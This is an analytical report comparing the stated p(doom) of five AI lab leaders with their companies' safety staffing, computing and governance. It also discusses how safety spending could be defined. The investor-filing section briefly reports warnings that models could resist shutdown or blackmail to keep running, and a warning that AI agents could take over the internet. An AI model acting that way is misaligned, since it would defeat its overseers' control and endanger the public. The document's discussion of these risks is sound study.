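# Whether AI companies whose leaders state higher odds of catastrophe spend more on safety

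## The question and the five companies

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current ability. They make the assistants Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Grok, and they compete for the same researchers, chips and customers. Some of their leaders have said publicly that AI could lead to catastrophe, and a few have given a percentage for the odds. It is far from clear that those percentages are related to how much each company spends on preventing catastrophe.

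Of the five leaders, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, state the highest odds of catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives Amodei's figure as 25% and Musk's as up to 20%. Their companies' safety grades are at opposite ends of the five. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of outside experts graded the safety practices of nine AI companies, placing Anthropic first and xAI below the other four companies discussed here.

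A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. The informal term borrows the mathematical notation for a probability, and people who quote one often have different disasters in mind. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, has put 10% to 20% on human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts more than 10% on extinction within the next decade. Amodei's figure is for things going "really, really badly", which leaves room for outcomes short of extinction. Axios uses "doom" to cover both people using AI to make a biological weapon and AI systems escaping human control. Two people could therefore agree on every fact and still quote different numbers, because one counts more kinds of disaster over a longer period.

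A company's stated odds are the probability of an AI catastrophe that its leader has given in public, either as a number or in words such as "not zero". Hubinger's p(doom) isn't part of Anthropic's stated odds because he doesn't run the company.

This report compares leaders' stated odds of catastrophe with their companies' safety resourcing, meaning the staff, computing power and money that a company gives to making its AI safe. Computing power is included because experiments on a large model need the same scarce chips that train the next one. Safety share is safety resourcing as a fraction of the company's total in the same unit. For example, a company with 100 safety researchers on a staff of 5,000 has twice as many as a company with 50 on a staff of 1,000, but its safety share is 2% rather than 5%.

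Sincerity means that the odds a leader states match the odds they believe. An insincere leader might overstate the danger to make a product sound powerful, or understate it to keep customers and regulators calm.

### Why odds and spending should go together

Someone who thinks a house fire is likely should pay more for sprinklers than someone who thinks it remote, and by the same reasoning AI leaders who see higher odds of catastrophe should spend more on safety. A safety programme is worth *p* × *r* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *r* is the fraction of that risk the programme removes and *L* is the loss if the disaster happens. If two leaders agree about *r* and *L*, the programme's value is proportional to *p*. For example, a programme that removes a tenth of the risk lowers the probability by two percentage points for a leader who puts it at 20%, but by only 0.2 points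 for one who puts it at 2%. The first leader should be willing to pay up to ten times as much.

The weakest part of the argument is *r*. A leader can believe that disaster is likely but that money can't do much about it yet, or that it will come from a competitor's model, which the leader's own safety team can't influence. Either belief makes *r* small, and then high odds justify little spending. The effect could also run the other way, since a leader who has already paid for a lot of safety work may quote lower odds because of it. Still, most people who hear a chief executive put the odds at "one in four" will expect the company to spend some money on safety.

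They have reason to look, since talk costs almost nothing and a frightening number can even be good for business. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, accused the frontier labs of gambling with people's lives, and Hubinger publicly backed him. Many readers, according to Axios, took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or a calculated piece of fear marketing, a few weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. (Axios itself thought neither, because prominent researchers had been saying similar things for years.)

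A company must file a prospectus, or S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public, and it is legally liable for misstatements in the filing. Anthropic used its S-1 to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". In the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, the columnist counted 42 appearances of the capitalised phrase "Company Purpose" and argued that good intentions in an official document bind nobody, citing Google's old "Don't be evil" as an example. The blogger thezvi made nearly the opposite complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arguing that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

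Promises have the same weakness. On the day of Anthropic's IPO, Amodei promised to keep investing in safety research and to take as long as necessary over new models. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, in a message that the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduces. That may well be true, but the Future of Life Institute points out that when Anthropic, OpenAI and the then head of Google DeepMind each endorsed the option of a pause in frontier development, all of them made it depend on rivals stopping too. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", with the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI particularly in mind. Spending is harder to fake, because a chip running a safety experiment can't train a product at the same time.

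### Who leads, owns and pays for each company

Because the argument about precaution concerns a person's beliefs and a budget belongs to a company, it matters whether the person who stated the odds also decides what the company spends.

At Anthropic the two are nearly the same. Amodei founded the company with his sister Daniela, its president, and five others. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) puts the company's workforce at 5,300 at the end of September 2026, up from under 1,000 at the end of 2024. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes the company's Nasdaq listing in November as the largest initial share sale on record, and its market value reached roughly $2 trillion on the first day. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100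 billion, but neither can outvote the founders.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual share structure on its opening pages. The seven founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds another that lets it elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The founders run the company under the board's oversight, but it is uncertain how strong a check the board would be in a dispute over safety. thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and describes it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

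OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is run by chief executive Sam Altman. It reorganised itself as a for-profit business in 2025 but left a separate charity, the OpenAI Foundation, in control. Microsoft owns slightly more of the company than the Foundation does, 27% against 26%, but only the Foundation appoints the board (Pritchard, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, 2026). The Foundation's interest was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including about $140 billion in shares, which suggests the company was then worth somewhere over $500 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who is well known for his concern about AI risk and once led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as their makers intend), joined the board and its safety committee in September 2026. The executives hold day-to-day power and can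 override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to take away from them.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, wholly owns Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder whose remarks about AI risk people usually quote, stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, after model delays and a series of prominent departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He is now the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a computer scientist who joined DeepMind in 2012, runs the lab. In an interview summarised in Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026), Kavukcuoglu called being at the frontier "priority zero", though he also said that Google would keep humans overseeing AI systems that help build their successors, for fear of losing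 control.

Alphabet expects to spend around $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and Google's management decides who gets the computing power. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that, less than two years later, Google cut the computing allocation of one of his teams in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI. Google could presumably cut a safety team's allocation too, however likely the head of the lab thinks a catastrophe is.

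Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has long controlled the company through a class of shares with extra votes. Meta is worth about $1.7 trillion, most of it built on Facebook, Instagram and advertising. Its frontier models come from Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI until Zuckerberg recruited him in 2025. The core group that builds the models has fewer than 200 people, according to Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026), and it relies on a much larger body of engineers elsewhere in the company. Zuckerberg controls the budget, and a separate group called Meta Compute, set up in January 2026, plans how to obtain and allocate computing capacity. News India Times' *Meta’s Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027* (2026) names the group's three leaders, and Wang isn't among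 them. This division of control matters because Wang and Zuckerberg may describe AI risk differently. The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Wang called for a fundamental rethink of how the industry develops advanced AI and how people will keep control of it.

xAI is no longer an independent company at all. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite business, bought it in February 2026 and then sold shares to the public in June at a valuation of about $1.8 trillion. The AI division has since gone by SpaceXAI and, after Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported another change of name in October, SpaceXSI. The Future of Life Institute still lists it as xAI, and the old name remains the least confusing. Ownership could shift again: SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, may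 agree to merge by the end of the year, according to Pritchard (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger*.

Musk still controls SpaceX, with about 82% of the votes according to Fortune, as cited in Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* (2026). Michael Nicolls is president of the AI division, but Musk reportedly monitors its chip use himself. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that he asked engineers to justify their use of computing power, warned that they could lose their jobs for wasting it, and ranked revenue per chip above benchmark scores.

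One could excuse a lab head at Google or Meta who is worried about catastrophe for a small safety budget, because someone else sets it. That excuse does not apply to Musk, and it applies only slightly to Amodei, who shares control of his company with six co-founders.

### Five cases and no audited budgets

The evidence is thin because none of the five companies publishes an audited safety budget. It consists of partial staff counts, scattered remarks about computing power, and indirect measures such as published research or the experts' grades. With only five companies, a single one can decide the result, most obviously xAI. Without xAI, the leader with the highest stated odds of catastrophe runs the company with the best grade.

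The five companies also have financial ties to one another. Google owns a large piece of Anthropic. SpaceX rents computing power to both, so Musk earns money from Anthropic, which scores higher on safety than his own company. Anthropic's payments alone should come to about $3 billion a month once it has all the capacity it ordered, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026).

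The answer also depends on the measure. Alphabet could easily spend more dollars on safety than Anthropic while giving it a far smaller share, and a grade that covers whistleblower rules and public disclosure doesn't measure spending at all. The share itself depends on what counts toward the total. Anthropic's lab is the whole company, whereas the labs at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are part of businesses that also sell advertisements or launch rockets. For instance, including the chips that SpaceX rents to Anthropic in xAI's total would lower the share of xAI's computing power that goes to safety, even if its researchers did the same work.

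## What the leaders have said the odds are

Of the five leaders, only Amodei and Musk give a percentage for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Altman and Hassabis describe the danger in words, and Zuckerberg rarely discusses it except to disagree with people who do. Amodei's and Musk's percentages refer to different events, so the wording and occasion of each estimate matter almost as much as the figure.

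### Dario Amodei, Anthropic

Amodei gave his best-known early figure in October 2023 on the Logan Bartlett Show, a technology podcast. He put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong, on the scale of human civilisation, at 10% to 25%. The figure covered several dangers, including models going wrong by themselves, misuse by people or governments, and conflict that the technology might provoke. He also noted that this left a 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine.

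Other people have repeated Amodei's number as the odds of a narrower event. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a 2025 column, defines p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity and then gives Amodei's as 10% to 25%. The figure he gave on the podcast also covered a civilisational disaster that left most people alive, which the column's definition excludes.

Amodei gave a single number on 17 September 2025, at the Axios AI+ DC Summit, when Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked him for his p(doom). He said he really hated the term, then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance of their going "really, really well" at 75%. Axios' *Amodei on AI* again explains the question as one about the destruction of humanity. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* describes the bad outcomes more broadly, including destabilised societies and severe misuse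 of AI as well as existential threats. Mint's version fits his own words better and also fits what he said in 2023.

Axios notes that he had used the 25% figure before, so it may not be an increase from the earlier range. His two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future in which AI is merely disappointing or does moderate harm. He was probably turning a loose impression into round numbers, so the gap between 25% and, say, 20% means little.

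In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the risks of powerful AI, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. He writes that he believes deeply in people's ability to prevail, which is consistent with expecting a good outcome three times out of four.

His more recent warnings describe the dangers in more detail but are less specific about the odds. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes a November 2025 interview in which he listed economic disruption, misuse and "losing control of the model" among the things his company was thinking about. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that in September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Because that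 warning is about what AI will be able to do and not how likely a takeover is, the 25% from 2025 remains the best statement of his odds.

### Elon Musk, xAI

Musk usually puts the odds at 10% to 20%, and the catastrophe he usually means is the end of humanity. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, he agreed with Hinton's estimate of about 10% or 20%. In February 2025, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was a 20% chance of annihilation. A few weeks later, on Senator Ted Cruz's podcast, he said 20% or maybe 10%, and when Cruz asked about timing, he answered five to ten years. That timeframe makes it his most precise statement, though he gave it off the cuff.

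Wikipedia's table of p(doom) estimates has listed Musk at roughly 10% to 30%, and 30% would put him above Amodei. But the highest figure he gave Rogan and Cruz was 20%, which is also the highest Axios reports, so 20% is the safer number to use.

His tone is much more optimistic than his estimate. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good. According to Axios, he added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, since he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". In August 2026 he told The Economist that money won't matter in 2036 because AI and robots will make goods so cheap. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, describes him as having consistently painted a utopian picture of AI's future. An 80% chance of abundance is consistent with a 20% chance of annihilation,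 but people who hear only about the abundance are unlikely to guess that he ranks among the most pessimistic leaders in the industry.

### Sam Altman, OpenAI

Altman has not given a number, but he has used some of the starkest language of the five. In a 2015 blog post, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a January 2023 interview, he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

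In May of that year he and Amodei both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People with very different estimates of that risk could reasonably sign it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% could, and so could someone who puts it at 1%, because the loss would be so large.

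He was no more exact in September 2026, when he told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes the remark in a passage on how fast the models are developing. It would be a stretch to turn this expression of uncertainty into a probability.

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that month, is much more definite. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and most people could then die (Axios). But he is one of several directors, and he doesn't say how likely it is that alignment won't improve.

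### Demis Hassabis and his colleagues, Google

Hassabis declined to give a figure when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked for one in July 2025. He thought a number would imply precision that nobody has, but he called the risk definitely non-zero and probably non-negligible. He too had signed the 2023 statement. Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, and the lab made most of the choices that outsiders can now examine under him, so his answer is the natural one to use for the company. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has said he fears losing control of AI but has not put odds on it.

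In August 2026, Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer and formerly its first chief operating officer, gave nearly the same answer as Hassabis. "It's not zero," she told Fortune, adding that anything beyond that would be a guess. She had also signed the 2023 statement, and she told Royle that it would be irresponsible not to talk about existential risk. Neither she nor Hassabis seems to have meant "not zero" as a way of dismissing the question.

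Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025 that he was optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios but that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". He argued that the higher the risk becomes, the more likely humanity is to rally to prevent catastrophe (Axios). So he seems to think catastrophe would be likely if nobody reacted, but less likely given the reaction he expects. His view matters because Google's management sets its AI lab's computing budget.

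The only numbers from the lab's founders are old. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, answered a questionnaire on the forum LessWrong in 2011. Asked about human extinction as a result of badly made AI, he put the chance of it happening within a year of something like human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. That range is too wide to rank him against Amodei or Musk.

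### Mark Zuckerberg, Meta

Zuckerberg has given no number. His best-known remark on the subject came in a Facebook Live broadcast in July 2017, when he was asked about Musk's warnings and said that people who drum up doomsday scenarios about AI were being pretty irresponsible. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Zuckerberg didn't sign the 2023 statement. In a July 2025 letter about "personal superintelligence", he acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly. That is less dismissive than his 2017 position, but he didn't go so far as to say that AI might kill everyone.

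Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was for years the company's most outspoken voice on AI risk. In June 2023 he called the idea of AI taking over the world preposterously ridiculous, and Wikipedia's table put his p(doom) below 0.01%. He has since left to found AMI Labs, and his view hasn't changed much. He says any estimate is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Axios).

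LeCun's figure, about 2,000 times lower than Musk's 20%, would put Meta last, but he never controlled the company's budget and no longer works there. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's most prominent AI executive, sounds much more worried. Using either man's opinion in place of Zuckerberg's would change Meta's place in the ranking even though Zuckerberg, who controls the budget, hadn't changed his mind.

### Evan Hubinger and the September 2026 dispute

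The argument over Hubinger's post in September 2026 shows how easily people can treat an employee's stated odds as the company's. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the argument, had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. The State of AI, a news site, reports that he described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. He wrote that no other human activity posed this level of danger, and his resignation post drew more than 110 million views on X.

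In his post backing Coxon, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios reports the percentage as Hubinger's own view, although the word "we" made it sound like the company's position.

Hubinger's figure is consistent with Amodei's. A 25% chance that things go very badly at some point could include a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, as well as disasters that people survive. But the two men could still disagree a great deal. For instance, if Amodei thinks most of the bad outcomes would involve misuse or political collapse, his odds of extinction could be well below Hubinger's.

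Hubinger leads an alignment team rather than the company, and people who take that job are more likely than average to think alignment might fail. Alignment researchers at the other four companies might well give alarming numbers too if surveyed. That would show that worried people go into alignment research, but it would reveal little about what their companies' executives believe.

Part of the dispute came from people hearing a researcher's estimate as if it were an engineer's. Axios suggests that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To outsiders, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Aircraft engineers can estimate failure rates from millions of flights, and Hubinger has no such record, but someone who can't rule out a 10% chance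 of extinction still has a very good reason to be alarmed.

### Different questions behind the same percentage

Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an interactive guide to AI scenarios, sorts published p(doom) figures by the question each speaker was answering. It identifies at least four questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will go very badly. Musk's 20% is an estimate for the first, and Amodei's 25% is for the last.

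The choice of question can change the answer by more than the gap between those two leaders. In an April 2023 post called *My views on "doom"*, Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, the probability that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the probability that humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years at 46%. He could truthfully have given either 20% or 46% as his p(doom).

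Time limits matter too. A probability *P* of disaster over *n* years corresponds to a constant yearly risk *p* through the formula

1 − *P* = (1 − *p*)^*n*

because humanity has to come through every one of the *n* years. Globaia uses this with *n* = 75 to convert forecasts for the year 2100 into yearly risks. Hubinger's 10% over ten years works out at about 1% a year. Hinton's figure is 10% to 20% over three decades, according to Royle, and even the top of that range comes to only about 0.7% a year. Hubinger is therefore the more pessimistic of the two about the near future, even though his headline number is the lower one.

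Amodei gave no time frame for his 25% estimate. Spread over ten years, it would mean a risk of about 2.8% a year, and over 75 years about 0.4%. If we take Musk's answer to Cruz literally and use the longer end of his window, his 20% over ten years is about 2.2% a year. Without a time frame from Amodei, we can't tell which of them is more worried about the next decade.

Speakers also differ over whether their odds account for what people will do about the danger. Christiano assumes in his warning that alignment doesn't improve, and Pichai used "pretty high" for the risk before humanity rallies to reduce it. Amodei's 25% seems to be what he expects after counting such efforts, including his own company's, since he told his audience that human choices and governance could still influence the outcome (Mint).

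A leader's forecast normally describes the risk that remains after safety work, but the reason to pay for that work is the risk that would exist without it. For example, a leader might think that catastrophe has a 40% chance if nobody does anything to prevent it and a 20% chance given the work that labs have planned. That leader would give a p(doom) of 20%, but the case for paying for the work is the 20 points it removes.

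Amodei and Musk give higher odds than three outside groups, though the questions differ here too. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Globaia reports a median of 10% among AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, double the previous year's figure. Hinton, whose own estimate is often quoted, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess" (Axios). The leaders' statements are therefore better used for a rough ordering than for exact ratios.

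### What the companies told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, for which the company is legally liable, is the closest it has come to stating the odds as a company. In the filing, dated 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if people misuse or weaponise it, if it replicates, or if its operators allow it a high degree of autonomy (Hindustan Times).

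CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights Anthropic's warnings that models could "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to keep themselves running. Anthropic also warns that AI systems that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be hard to detect. It doubts that even the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The filing's warning is much weaker, though, than Amodei's remark at the Axios summit that things had a 25% chance of going really badly. The filing warns that AI *could* pose such risks under certain conditions, and someone who put the odds at one in ten thousand could honestly agree. So the prospectus supports the claim that Anthropic's management takes extinction seriously as a possibility, but it neither confirms nor undermines the 25%.

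The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the wording of Anthropic's filing plays the danger down. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering trouble. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. The risk section takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, but much of it covers the worries of any large business, such as keeping key staff and satisfying regulators, and a long list can make an extraordinary risk look routine.

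I don't think the contrast proves that Amodei privately doubts his own number.

Lawyers write prospectuses, and they almost never put a probability on any risk. The softer wording may reflect legal convention more than a change in the leaders' views.

SpaceX's filing is a useful comparison because Musk's spoken odds of catastrophe are nearly as high as Amodei's. SpaceX gave 38 of more than 250 pages to risk factors (Mint). The summary of the main risks to the business in its *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus of June 2026, ranges from delays to the Starship rocket to Musk's control of the votes. It covers AI regulation, shortages of chips and power, and the newness of the AI division, but not AI escaping human control or killing people on a large scale. A longer passage on AI products lists deepfakes, bias, "AI deception" and the legal trouble that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes might cause.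 It also lists new AI safety laws in California and New York as a possible source of cost and delay.

SpaceX tells investors that it wants to put people on the Moon and Mars because humanity faces existential threats that could wipe out civilisation (Fortune (2026)). Its document for shareholders doesn't mention the risk that AI could cause human extinction, which its lawyers may have thought irrelevant to shareholders. Anthropic's lawyers included that risk in theirs.

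### The order of the five

Amodei's stated odds are the highest, at 25% to Musk's top figure of 20%, but Amodei's figure covers bad futures in general and Musk's covers only extinction. If fewer than four in five of Amodei's bad futures end in extinction, his odds of extinction are below 20% and Musk's top figure is higher. Musk could also come first if we used the 30% at the top of Wikipedia's range. We can therefore be much more confident that these two rank highest than about which of them comes first.

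Altman and Hassabis tie for third. Altman's language is more dramatic and Hassabis's more careful, but neither has given a figure, and guessing one from tone would rank them by speaking style. If Pichai represented Google instead of Hassabis, his "pretty high" would be a reason to put Google alone in third. Zuckerberg is last because he has been dismissive in the past and has said little since, though his actual estimate could be any number.

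| Place | Leader | Stated odds | Event | How sure the place is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% (2025); 10–25% (2023) | Things go "really, really badly"; no deadline | Moderately sure; Musk could be first on his highest figure or on extinction alone |
| 2 | Elon Musk, xAI | Usually 10–20% | AI ends humanity; once, within five to ten years | Sure of the top two, less sure of second |
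| 3= | Sam Altman, OpenAI | No number; "lights out for all of us" as the worst case | Extinction, with no deadline | Tied with Hassabis; fairly sure of a place below Musk |
| 3= | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No number; non-zero and probably non-negligible | p(doom), which he left undefined | Tied with Altman; Google would move up if Pichai's words counted |
| 5 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No number; dismissive in 2017, brief mentions of safety since | None specified | Fairly sure, but it rests mostly on silence |

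## What counts as spending on safety

Comparing the resources companies devote to safety requires deciding which work counts. Research that looks for signs of deception inside a model clearly does. An engineer who blocks spam accounts and a lawyer who answers privacy complaints may also work in a department with "safety" in its name, but their work does little to prevent human extinction. A company can honestly report a large or small figure, depending on whom it includes.

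### Three circles of safety work

Safety work can be sorted into three categories, each contained in the next. The narrowest is technical research aimed at preventing catastrophe by keeping AI systems under control and acting as intended. It includes alignment, interpretability (trying to work out what the numbers inside a model represent), and AI control (techniques for limiting the harm a model can do even if it has goals its makers didn't intend).

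The middle circle adds security against theft of the model and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Many people also class these tests as technical safety research, but this report puts them in the middle circle because a test only measures a danger, and someone still has to act on the result.

The wide definition of safety spending also includes privacy staff, policy staff and safeguards work, which protects products in use through filters, abuse detection and account enforcement. Most of this work deals with fraud, harassment and legal trouble.

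Researchers and companies differ on what counts as safety spending. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) studies "safe AI development", which it defines as developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. This includes the narrow circle and tests for dangerous abilities, but excludes corrections to systems already on the market, measures against theft and the use of AI for cyber defence.

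In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe their technical safety teams and to distinguish immediate product safety from forward-looking research. Anthropic listed its safeguards team alongside alignment and interpretability, and Meta included a security team. Adding up the staff on each company's list would therefore count different kinds of work.

### Hard cases at the borders

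Delaney and colleagues identify three commercial reasons for a company to do safety research: it improves the company's reputation, satisfies regulators or makes the product more useful. These reasons suggest asking, in hard cases, whether a leader who put the odds of catastrophe at zero would still pay for the work. If so, the spending is little evidence of the odds the company's actual leader believes.

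Training a model to follow instructions is the hardest case to classify. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and training then makes the kind they prefer more likely. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, but it also makes a chatbot much more helpful, so any company selling one would want it.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how much common safety benchmarks measure beyond general ability. They combined the results of 12 ability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated that score's rank correlation with each safety benchmark, which runs from -1 if the two rank the models in opposite orders to 1 if they rank them in the same order. For MT-Bench, which grades how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation was 0.79, higher than the average of about 0.68 among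 the ability tests themselves. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score on MT-Bench just by training a bigger model.

Ren and colleagues would count work as safety research only if researchers can empirically separate its goals from general ability. That rule is strict, since a method could make models both safer and more capable. It is also easier to apply to benchmarks than to people, whose projects often serve both purposes. Still, the result is a good reason to leave ordinary instruction training out of the narrow definition of safety spending.

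Whether research on human feedback counts as safety work can change the total a lot. Of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 31 were about improving human feedback. Some of these deal with how people could supervise an AI system whose work they can't check, a problem that matters most if AI becomes much more capable than its makers. Research on that problem should count even under a narrow definition of safety, but feedback training that makes today's product more pleasant to use shouldn't.

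Interpretability is easier to place. A company unworried about catastrophe might fund a little of it, because engineers could use it to find out why a model makes mistakes and some regulators want AI decisions to be explainable. Such a company would have much less reason to fund a large team searching for hidden goals. Interpretability therefore goes in the narrow circle, though including it may overcount safety spending.

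Cyber defence doesn't fit in any one circle. Protecting a model from theft keeps it from criminals and hostile governments, but it also keeps it from competitors, and any company would pay for that. A tool that finds weaknesses in customers' software may make the world safer, but it is also a product. I would count protection of the company's own models in the middle circle and leave out the customer tools. Even then, the middle circle would be hard to measure because companies rarely disclose what they invest in protecting their models, according to the Future of Life Institute.

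### People, computing power and money

Safety resources can be measured in three units, and a company can look high on one and low on another. Staff are the easiest for outsiders to estimate, because researchers put their names on papers and list their jobs on LinkedIn. Staff are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE equals one person working full time. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for FTEs but told them to count each person once, by their main team. These two methods can give different answers. For example, ten engineers who each spend half a day a week on safety add up to one FTE, but none of them would appear in a count by main team.

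Measuring safety spending by computing power can give a very different result from measuring it by staff, because research projects vary enormously in how many chips they need. A theorist may need almost none, while an experiment that retrains a large model may need thousands. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI smarter than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team had about 25 people by the time OpenAI disbanded it, though OpenAI had promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured when it announced the team. His sources said the team never got close to that share.

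Chips also vary in quality. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, reports that the computing power the team did receive was on the company's oldest hardware. An old chip does less work in an hour than a new one, so a share measured in chip-hours could overstate how much computing power a company gives its safety researchers if they get the older chips.

A measure in money includes salaries, chips and grants to outside researchers, and the other two units miss the grants. But it is easy to accidentally compare money with people. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, starts from a rough estimate of how the companies are staffed, then describes investment in "safety-oriented roles" as a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. She may well be right about the imbalance, but most of the money going into those systems probably buys chips, so a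 fair comparison would include the chips that safety researchers use.

### A share of what?

The share of a company's resources spent on safety shows how much its leaders prioritize it better than the absolute amount does. The absolute amount would matter most if the question were whether humanity is doing enough safety research.

Dividing safety staff by total staff works poorly for Meta, since Zuckerberg wouldn't move advertising salespeople to alignment research if he became more worried about catastrophe. Dividing by research staff excludes the salespeople but is still unfair to Google DeepMind, which does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models.

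Finke ran into the same problem in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which estimated the share of three labs' publications that concerned safety. A commenter objected that Google DeepMind's science work inflated its total. The commenter cared about the fraction of work on frontier language models that goes to safety, but the labs publish little of that work.

The number of staff working on frontier models is therefore the best denominator, though it is also the hardest for outsiders to determine. Even a company's own managers would have to decide whether to count an engineer who keeps the data centre running.

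A share should also come with the date of the total it is measured against. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether that meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the final year. If OpenAI's total grew tenfold in the meantime, 20% of the old total would be 2% of the new one.

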